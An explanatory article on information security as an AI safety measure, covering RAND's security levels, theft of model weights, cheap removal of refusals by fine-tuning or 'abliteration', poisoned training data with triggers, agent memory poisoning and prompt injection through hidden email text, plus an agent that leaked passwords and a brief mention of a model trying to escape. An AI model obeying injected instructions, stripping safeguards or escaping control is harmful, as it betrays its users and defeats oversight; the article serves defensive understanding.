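# Information security as a safety measure for AI systems of any design

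## What does information security mean for an AI developer?

Information security is the practice of keeping information secret, unaltered and available to the people who need it. For a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI), the most valuable thing to protect is often the AI model itself. A modern model is a very large file of numbers, so anyone who copies it can use the model's abilities if they have the computers to run it. Tampering with the file can also change how the model behaves.

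Some researchers who worry about dangerous AI systems count this protection as a safety measure in its own right, alongside alignment and use safeguards. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Use safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and account monitoring meant to stop users from doing harm with a model. Security is attractive mainly because a company can guard a model without knowing how it works inside or what goals it has acquired.

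### Weights: expensive to make, cheap to copy

Engineers call the numbers in the file weights. A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which developers feed the network examples and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The final weights hold what the model has learned.

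Developing a leading AI system takes several stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model with selected examples and rewards for good outputs, which takes less computing but a great deal of human labour. The same report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, attributes 47–67% of development cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. It estimates that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year.

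Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Our World in Data calculates that they take up about 700 gigabytes, or four bytes per weight, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Frontier models, those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time, take up terabytes.

RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, based its case for guarding weights on this gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of using it. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, quotes reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the money spent on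 training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old now, but the argument depends on the size of the gap rather than the exact amounts. A thief with the weights doesn't need the training chips, the data or the years of research, only computers for inference and the layout of the network, which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the weights.

Theft of this kind is also hard to undo. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, and cites press reports on models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, there is no longer any point in guarding a particular copy of the weights.

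The size of model weights helps the defender, because moving terabytes out of a building or across a network takes time and leaves traces, which gives a company a chance to notice. A developer's other secrets lack that protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, covers the methods and know-how that make training or running models more effective. These insights are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a good one can leak in a casual conversation. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but still needs chips, data and engineers to turn a stolen insight into a model.

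### Where a model lives

Developers keep weights mostly in data centres, buildings full of the chips that training and inference require, but Thiergart (2025) mentioned in *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, that some weights still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Customers of a closed model never receive the weights. They type into a website or app, or their software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers run the model and return the output. Because commercial customers expect this to work at any hour, the weights have to sit behind a service that faces the internet, which RAND describes as a serious limit on how far a company can isolate them.

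RAND distinguishes five environments in which a model needs protection:

- **Training**, while the weights are still taking shape.
- **Research**, chiefly work on large models that have already gone through training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). RAND leaves research on smaller models aside.
- **Internal deployment**, the developer's own use of the model.
- **Public API deployment**, which covers inference for outside customers, fine-tuning on their behalf, and the release of token probabilities along with the text.
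- **On-premises deployment**, where a separate organisation runs the model independently.

Different people and machines have access to the weights in each of these places. A well-guarded API does little good if a research cluster holds a second copy of the weights behind a weak password, and RAND stresses that thieves can use whichever route the defender has neglected.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

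Confidentiality, one of the three aims of information security, means keeping secrets secret. For an AI developer, the obvious threat to it is exfiltration of model weights, meaning their unauthorised copying out of the developer's systems. Thiergart pointed out that anyone who holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

Integrity means that systems stay as their owners left them. An attacker might slip doctored examples into a model's training data so that the finished model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears, then collects confidential material and sends it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier developers see this kind of poisoning as a growing concern. Such an attack is easy to overlook because nothing has to go missing.

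Availability means that systems keep working. Sabotage of a data centre could stop a training run or cut off every customer at once. Thiergart worried that once AI models do much of the work of AI research, a developer that loses weeks to sabotage might never catch up with a rival. This is conjecture, and she said that nobody knows how long a recovery would take.

RAND's 2024 report covers only the confidentiality of model weights. It acknowledges that integrity and availability matter but sets them aside, so a high rating on RAND's scale is not evidence that a developer could detect a poisoned dataset. The three aims can also conflict. At RAND's top level of protection, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault, so confidentiality takes priority over restoring service.

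### Models, systems and agents

A model alone does very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An AI agent's architecture is the way its model, memory, tools and the software linking them are put together. These designs can differ widely.

One company may build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. When a customer types a question, a filter checks it, the model produces a reply, and a second filter checks the reply before it appears on the screen. The system then sits idle until the next message. It cannot act on anything outside the conversation.

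A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code starts from a goal, such as fixing a bug. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, sends the goal to the model, runs the commands in its reply, returns the results and repeats the cycle, perhaps hundreds of times. The agent can read and write files, and it may keep notes between sessions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers all of this in its definition of an agent as an AI that makes plans, adapts over many uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings, for instance on the web or by delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

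A chatbot and an agent could run on the same weights. For the security team, they differ mainly in what they can access, since the agent needs permissions and working credentials that the chatbot does not.

### From career advice to a scale

In a post about careers, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser (2019) argued that capable attackers, including states, would try to steal from leading AI projects. Theft could let malicious or incautious people deploy very advanced AI first. It could also intensify the race between projects and leave too little time for alignment research and testing. Zabel and Muehlhauser described this view as common among people who had studied the matter for years, though with much disagreement over details. They wrote the post partly because Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where they worked, had been looking since February 2018 for a security expert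 to help its grantees, without success. They guessed that current demand was for 3 to 15 specialists.

The Effective Altruism Forum's reading list *Information security* dates that post to 20 June 2019. It also lists *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (May 2022), by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, which turned from careers to what protecting AI projects would involve. In 2023, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*.

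All of this left open how much security is enough and against which attackers. After an interim version in 2023, RAND answered with two matching scales. One rates attackers by operational capacity (OC), and the other rates protection by security level (SL). Each security level should withstand an attacker with the same OC number. The table condenses RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

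| Grade | Attacker (OC): people, time and budget for one operation | Typical attackers | Protection (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional skill; several days; up to $1,000; no existing infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; hackers who send untargeted attacks to everyone | Likely to thwart amateur attempts |
| 2 | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000; personal hacking infrastructure, no existing access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Likely to thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
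| 3 | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million; major attack infrastructure. Alternatively, an insider with smaller means but significant access | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely to thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| 4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations; a year; up to $10 million; state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Likely to thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
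| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; several years; up to $1 billion; infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | Could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions |

RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that will "likely" withstand attack, but SL5 only as one that could plausibly be claimed to. SL3 covers two different kinds of attacker, criminal syndicates and lone employees with a grudge. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only in part. SL2 therefore does not cover insider threats, meaning harm by people with authorised access, and RAND calls these one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

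### How RAND built the levels, and what a rating is worth

The scales rest largely on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people (its conclusion says 31): six government security specialists, six from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts with experience at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists. The research team listed 38 attack vectors (distinct ways into a protected system) and asked the experts to rate how feasible each one was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The team then placed each defensive measure in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1. For example, eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker grades of attacker and higher for OC4 or OC5, so protection against them appears only near the top of the scale. The team adjusted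 the result after further rounds of consultation.

Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower half of the scale is therefore much better supported than the upper half. The experts' affiliations also matter when interpreting the scores, since 14 of the 32 worked for the companies whose security the scale would measure. These experts know the systems best, and their employers would bear the costs of strict requirements.

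The feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND warns that the risk of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. As an illustration, if a defence stops 95% of operations and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. By RAND's definition, the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, though not all against one company.

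RAND calls its lists of measures benchmarks, and states that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". In a separate study of the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, RAND identifies four elements of a regime: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. The benchmarks offer a draft of the security requirements but do not cover the other three elements. The scale also applies to one kind of asset at a time. Since 2026 RAND has used separate labels for weights (WSL) and algorithmic insights (ISL), and a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights.

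A claim that a company "is at SL3" is therefore an estimate by whoever makes it. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, gave such ratings in her 2025 talk and described them as her own estimation, because the companies' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere".

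## Why does security help whatever design an AI system has?

The work of guarding a file is much the same whether the file holds a chatbot, a chess program or a model with goals that nobody has noticed. An argument for counting information security among the safety measures starts from this fact:

1. Most of an AI system's dangerous or valuable abilities sit in a file that people can copy.
2. Running the file costs far less than making it.
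3. The developer cannot monitor or switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computers.
4. Whoever holds the copy can remove its trained refusals with further training.
5. Keeping people away from the file therefore lowers the risk, and a security team can do so without knowing how the system works inside or what goals it has.

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, gave the first four steps in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Jeffrey Ladish stressed the practical side of the conclusion in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He thinks companies are doing badly, but that securing weights, unlike alignment, requires no new fundamental science, and he calls it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety.

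### Why guard the weights?

An AI developer has secrets besides its models' weights, including its training data, its code and the models' architecture (the layout of the network, which engineers fix before training begins). One of the two reasons RAND gave for concentrating on weights is their value, since a thief who has them can skip all the work of training. GPT-4's training data alone reportedly came to more than ten terabytes.

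RAND's other reason is that weights are easier to guard than architectures or training data. An architecture contains so little information that an engineer can memorize it, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to look for better designs or make the model run faster. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had sole control of them. RAND also leaves source code out of its scope, and the reasoning about architecture seems to apply to code too, since programmers need to read the code they work on.

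Very few people, even inside the company, need direct access to the weights, so a developer can put them behind an interface that never outputs them.

For these reasons, weights are the best single thing to guard, but some dangerous information can exist outside them. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A mathematical discovery might fit on a few pages, which a thief could copy and use without the model.

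The cost of making a model has probably risen since RAND wrote. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek news report from December 2026, puts the investment behind the strongest models in the billions of dollars. Nevo regarded the cost of running a stolen model as negligible by comparison, which was fair in 2024 but is a less safe assumption for systems that do a lot of computing for each answer.

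Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value as they go out of date. Nevo replied that it depends on what the thief wants. If countries are competing for the best models, a newer generation makes an old one less useful, though theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If someone wants to use a model to do something terrible, a company's release of a better one a few months later makes no difference.

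### What can a thief do with a copy?

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can watch what customers ask, close accounts and repair a faulty safeguard for every user at once. None of these measures works on a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

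The copy keeps its trained refusals at first, but researchers have found several cheap ways to remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects some of the results. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples to remove a model's safeguards.

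Those experiments used older models, but OpenAI got a similar result with one of its newer models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers used further reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss, which had gone through extensive safety training, for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%. With a little tuning, the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

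A thief may be able to remove a model's refusals without any training. *Fool's Gold* (2026) recounts work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal in chat models depends on a small part of the network's internal activity. The activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a consistent difference between two such lists is a direction. An attacker compares the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction that separates them and cancels it. Hobbyists call this "abliteration". It is more complicated with newer models, in which refusal does not lie along a single direction, and poorly chosen comparison requests can produce a direction that does nothing useful.

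People have removed refusals from open-weight models despite these difficulties. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit of public repositories that found more than 8,600 safety-modified versions of such models, with tens of millions of downloads. Someone who wants an open model without refusals can often download one.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models whose developers published the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so researchers have had no stolen frontier model to study. But there is little reason to expect the guardrails of closed models to be harder to remove. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) mentions an experiment that removed GPT-4's guardrails by training it on 340 examples. A thief with the weights would have more freedom to change the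 model than a customer who can only submit examples for training.

Developers and academics are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering. *Decoy Direction Optimization* proposes one that is meant to make attacks harder, but does not promise complete safety. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training, so an attacker could weaken them by training for longer. The proposals are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) says that researchers choose different attacks, assumptions and measures, and it tries to provide a common test by running nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

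Filtering the training data looks more promising than protecting refusals. Further training can easily remove refusals, but it can less easily supply knowledge that the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the original training data can prevent adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. They also mention OpenAI's finding that maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did not reach the company's thresholds for high capability. The fourth step of the argument is therefore well supported for refusals, but a thief who removes them gets only the abilities that the weights contain.

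### What does a security team still have to know?

Developers may not need to know a model's goals to guard it, but they need to know something about its abilities to decide how heavily to guard it. Strict protection is expensive, so someone has to judge which models need it. RAND describes the assessment of large-scale risks from models as a nascent field. It suggests that developers could apply strong measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. Security would then depend less on good evaluations, but developers would guard some harmless models more than necessary.

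Security also lowers risk only if somebody would otherwise steal the weights. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim thought that spies might not target laboratories working on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) if governments did not recognise it as a strategic technology. But they expected these laboratories to develop more useful applications as they got closer to their goal. The National Security Agency is now issuing warnings about AI companies' discoveries, which leaves little doubt about government interest.

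A further assumption is that the model is safer with the developer than with a thief. Securing the weights does not prevent harm from the developer's own use or from paying customers. It also achieves less if other people can get the same abilities from an open-weight model or by distillation. A model that tries to escape poses a different security problem, since it starts with access that an outside thief lacks.

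RAND also assumed that frontier models are large and constantly available online. It expects its findings to apply to other frontier models with these properties. Not every AI system has them, and the argument differs for a chat model on a server, a system that depends on heavy inference, a small model on a phone, an agent with tools, and an agent that keeps learning.

### A chat model behind an interface

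The argument best fits a chat model that runs on the developer's servers, because RAND had this sort of system in mind. The developer has to guard every copy of the weights, the software that loads them and the accounts of people who can change that software. These tasks don't depend on how the model reasons or what its goals are. An engineer could replace the network with a completely different type and keep most of the locks, logs and access rules.

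Some misuse gets past these defences because it requires no theft. The GPT-4 result came from OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that training on innocuous data can weaken refusals too. A company that screens customers' data for harmful examples will therefore miss some of the data that weakens refusals.

Weight security cannot prevent this, but it keeps the altered model on the developer's servers, where the developer can still monitor or withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* makes a similar comparison with published weights, for which removing safeguards is far cheaper and irreversible.

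### A system that depends on heavy inference

Some recent systems owe much of their performance to writing out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they give a result. The computing this takes for each answer weakens the claim that a stolen model is cheap to run.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) considers a future in which training compute levels off at roughly the amount used for GPT-5, while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold. The same chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies of the model at once. A thief who stole the weights would still have to pay for the inference. If inference makes up most of the cost of using the model at scale, stealing the weights saves relatively little.

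RAND's old prices illustrate the effect. Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens at half a cent per thousand, or five cents in total. A thief could run 1.56 billion such tasks before the inference bill reached the $78 million that GPT-4 cost to train. If every task needs a hundred times as many tokens, each one costs five dollars, and the thief reaches $78 million after 15.6 million tasks. That makes the theft much less attractive to someone who wants to run a business on the model, but five dollars per task will hardly deter someone who wants help with one dangerous project.

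Ord makes the same exception. Heavy inference may even make things easier for an attacker who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons, because more models can reach the required level if someone spends enough on running them. He also softened his conclusion. The first version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), from February, stated that rapid growth of inference in deployment would "lower" the importance of securing weights, while the October version has "somewhat lower".

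The hundredfold scenario may not come about. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute, with the gains often levelling off after a few orders of magnitude. Developers can also use the extra inference during training, by having one model work on problems at length and then training another on the results. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1. He finds the consequences of using inference this way less clear, but it would seem to restore the original argument for security, since the benefits of that compute end up in weights that a thief can copy.

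*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, points out that a system that gets its ability from inference may have fewer weights than an equally capable one that got it from training. Its smaller file would be easier to smuggle out under a limit on outgoing data. According to the post, high running costs would probably be a serious obstacle for terrorist groups. The post also suggests that if one state steals a model from another, the state with more chips and electricity may still have the advantage.

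The developer of an inference-heavy system therefore still has good reason to guard the weights, especially against thieves who need only a few answers. It also has to guard its chips and cloud accounts more carefully than before, because an intruder who runs the model on the developer's hardware pays nothing for inference.

### A small model on a phone

A model that runs entirely on a phone meets neither of RAND's assumptions. The file is small, and the developer delivers a copy to every customer. Encryption may slow down people who want to extract the weights, but the customer's own phone has to decrypt them to run the model.

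Modified versions of small models are already common. *Decoy Direction Optimization* cites an audit in which more than half of the safety-modified models were in GGUF, a file format for running models on consumer hardware.

The argument for secrecy largely fails here. What the developer can still guard is the model before release and the channel that delivers updates, since an attacker who tampers with either might change the model on a great many phones at once. The main decision comes earlier, when the developer chooses whether to put a given ability on phones at all, and it cannot make that choice sensibly without knowing what the model can do. This may be tolerable for as long as small models lack the most dangerous abilities. (A phone app that merely passes questions to a server is a different matter, because the weights stay with the developer.)

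### An agent with tools

Guarding a model's weights matters just as much when the model has tools, but the tools give attackers other targets. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides an agent into the model, its guardrails, its tools and the harness (also called scaffolding). An attacker who wants to read a company's email doesn't need the weights if the company's agent can already open the inbox.

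Agents can also expose secrets when nobody is attacking them. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the variables on the computer and leaked working passwords. Narrower permissions might have prevented this, because the assistant could not have leaked passwords it could not read. Better protection of the model's weights would not have helped.

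Many of the measures that restrict an agent are ordinary security measures and depend little on the model. A sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), a block on outgoing network traffic or a limit on which files a program may open works the same way whichever model the agent uses. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a single malicious instruction might do limited damage if the agent is tightly sandboxed, but could cause a data leak if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

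Choosing the restrictions does require knowing the system's design. A browsing agent needs web access, but a coding agent may be able to do most of its work without it. The Frontier Model Forum says more generally that agents differ substantially in architecture and so need different controls.

### An agent that keeps learning

An agent can keep learning after release if it saves notes outside the model and consults them in later sessions, or if its developer keeps updating the weights with data from its use. An agent that relies on notes stores some of its ability outside the weights, so a thief who copies only the weights doesn't get what it learned through those notes. The notes may also contain a customer's secrets, which a thief could learn without copying the weights. The developer, or the customer who runs the agent, therefore has to guard both the weights and the notes.

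Tampering with the notes is the less familiar danger. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, a researcher at Cisco, discusses MemoryTrap, a method that could compromise Claude Code's memory but no longer works. A single poisoned entry could spread to other sessions, other users and the subordinate agents that carry out parts of a task. Habler recommends treating memories as carefully as passwords and identities, by tracking their origins, giving them expiry dates and requiring explicit authorisation.

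An attacker may not have to break into anything to plant false information in an AI agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis by the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and retrieves it weeks later during an unrelated task. So far, mostly researchers have used this technique. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that attackers are not yet using it widely and that organisations have some time to prepare.

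A developer can record a digital fingerprint of a finished model's approved file and check later copies against it. If the weights legitimately change every day, the fingerprint changes too, so the developer can't use it to tell useful learning from poisoned learning. Even without an attacker, the model may become less likely to refuse harmful requests, because training on harmless data can have this effect. Protecting a learning agent from theft still depends little on its design, but protecting its integrity requires someone to understand how it learns in order to decide which changes to accept.

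### Malicious instructions are a separate problem

A company could keep intruders out of all its servers and still lose control of an agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, works when a system does not clearly separate instructions it should follow from outside material it should only read. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email contains hidden text that directs the recipient's agent to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker, who gets them without stealing a password or copying the model's weights.

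Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, tested agents that use models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents had to check other people's code for security problems, a use that companies advertise for them. The researchers hid instructions in the material that the agent would examine. They report that the agent then ran an attacker's commands on the user's computer, despite its existing safeguards.

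In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four other teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026, and traces all four attacks to the same flaw. Bengio and colleagues present developers' figures showing that the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

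Developers can train a model to give its owner's instructions priority over text from outsiders, or add classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to flag suspicious inputs. Both methods make a successful attack less likely but not impossible. CaMeL, a stricter design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, turns the user's command into code in a restricted programming language. A special interpreter runs the code, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. The interpreter could, for instance, refuse to send a private document to an address that came from a stranger's email.

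A simpler rule is to deny an agent at least one of the three things that together make such leaks possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and communication with the outside world. Practitioners call the combination the "lethal trifecta". An email agent that handles only messages from trusted senders is safer, but it can't answer an enquiry from a new customer.

AI Now doubts that such measures will be enough. It argues that current models cannot tell untrusted data from safe instructions and that developers cannot fix this within the model itself. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It also doubts that human approval would solve the problem, because people under time pressure tend to approve requests without checking them carefully. The Frontier Model Forum also warns against relying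 on detection alone. Their main disagreement is over whether restrictions outside the model can make up for its weakness. AI Now's experiment is good evidence that the safeguards on the agents it tested were inadequate, but weaker evidence against a design like CaMeL, which enforces its rules outside the model.

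## How could people steal or tamper with a frontier model?

A hidden instruction in an email can make an agent act against its owner, but stealing the model's weights requires access to the systems of the developer or of someone else who holds a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defined the security levels, sorts 38 attack vectors into nine categories and gives real cases for most of them. Few of the victims were AI companies, so the cases are better evidence of what attackers can do than of what has happened to frontier developers.

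### Nine kinds of attack

The most familiar kind of attack makes a computer run commands that its owner never authorised. It usually relies on a software flaw, often an old one that the victim hasn't fixed. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. RAND gives market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million for a single zero-day, and expects capable states to have many at once. But attackers don't always need a zero-day. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began on an employee's home computer, where media software lacked an update that had been available for more than two years. The intruder recorded the employee's typing and got a password to sensitive company material.

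Attackers who can log in as an employee may not need a software flaw. In 2022 someone broke into Uber through social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or access). The attacker also got past the authentication app that Uber used as a second check.

Undermining the encryption or login systems themselves is harder, but intelligence agencies have done it. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened the encryption its customers relied on.

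Attackers can sometimes bypass the main security system. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, because one access token gave access to more of its cloud storage than intended. A leak that size might well be large enough to contain a frontier model.

AI software adds its own vulnerabilities because developers build it quickly and often rely on unaudited code. Flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. RAND's AI-specific category also includes model extraction, which is working out a model's weights from its answers. Researchers have used this method to recover one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access.

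Cutting a network off from the internet does not fully protect it. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware in 15 years that reached isolated networks on USB devices, and suspected that states were behind all of them. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks unintentionally communicated with the internet about 300 times a year. RAND puts side-channel attacks, which pick up physical traces of computing such as sound or power use, in the same category. Many experts doubt that anyone could leak terabytes of weights this way, but an attacker might get the short key that decrypts them.

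Physical theft takes little expertise if the data are stored somewhere insecure. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records of 17.5 million people on a laptop, which somebody stole. Suppliers are another weak point. The hackers who took customer data from the retailer Target first broke into its heating and air-conditioning contractor, which had access to Target's network.

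RAND's last category, human intelligence, covers bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, among other methods. The closest AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. He copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while building ties with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

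### What do the feasibility scores mean?

The RAND experts scored the chance of success from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The table lists all the scores by attacker category, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top operations of the most capable states).

| Category | Attack vectors and scores (OC1-OC2-OC3-OC4-OC5) |
|---|---|
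| Running unauthorised code | Flaws with a patch that the victim has not installed (3-4-4-5-5); reported flaws without a full patch (2-2-3-4-5); zero-days at scale (1-1-2-4-5); individual zero-days (1-2-4-5-5) |
| Compromising existing credentials | Exposed credentials (3-3-4-5-5); social engineering (3-4-5-5-5); expanding access already gained (2-3-5-5-5); password guessing and cracking (2-2-3-3-4) |
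| Undermining the access control system | Flaws in encryption or authentication (1-1-2-3-3); intentional backdoors (1-1-1-2-2); flaws in its code (1-1-2-3-4); secrets that a protocol depends on (1-1-2-2-3) |
| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings or unenforced policies (2-2-3-3-3); less secure copies (2-2-3-5-5); less secure login routes (1-1-2-3-4) |
| AI-specific attacks | Existing flaws in machine-learning tools (1-2-4-4-5); sabotaged machine-learning supplies (1-2-4-5-5); prompts that trigger code (2-3-4-4-4); model extraction (1-1-1-2-3); distillation (1-1-2-2-3) |
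| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Isolated networks (1-1-2-2-4); side channels (1-1-1-2-3); eavesdropping and wiretaps (1-1-2-4-5) |
| Unauthorised physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems (1-1-3-3-4); planted portable devices (2-2-4-4-4); devices in other locations (1-1-3-4-5); evading entry controls (1-1-1-3-5); breaking hardware protection (1-1-1-2-3); military takeover (1-1-1-1-2); armed break-in (1-1-1-2-4) |
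| Supply chain | Services and equipment (1-2-4-5-5); outside code and infrastructure (1-2-4-5-5); vendors with access to information (1-1-2-3-4) |
| Human intelligence | Extortion (1-1-4-4-5); bribes and cooperation (1-1-4-4-5); placing a job candidate (1-1-1-3-5); leverage over the organisation (1-1-1-3-5); approved access (1-1-2-3-5) |

Even amateurs score above 1 on ten of the 38 vectors, and top state operations score 5 on 20. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the most widely available protections, roughly SL1, so a 5 does not mean that these operations would succeed against a leading developer four times out of five. (If an attack targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had it.) An attack also counts as a success if it only brings the thief closer to the weights, and a complete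 theft may need several such steps, each of which could fail.

Nevo and colleagues say eight attack vectors are likely infeasible for anyone below OC4, but their table lists nine that score 1 up to OC3 and higher after that: intentional backdoors, model extraction, side channels, evading entry controls, breaking hardware protection, armed break-in, military takeover, placing a job candidate and leverage over the organisation. They may have left out military takeover, which scores only 2 even for OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals might overlook these methods.

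The label "likely infeasible" is also generous, because a score of 1 allows up to a 20% chance of success. Suppose a criminal group tried all nine methods on a weakly protected company, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. The real figure is surely much lower, because 20% is the top of the range and few gangs would attempt a military takeover. But RAND's cut-off is a rough way to set priorities, and a score of 1 does not mean that a developer is safe from a method.

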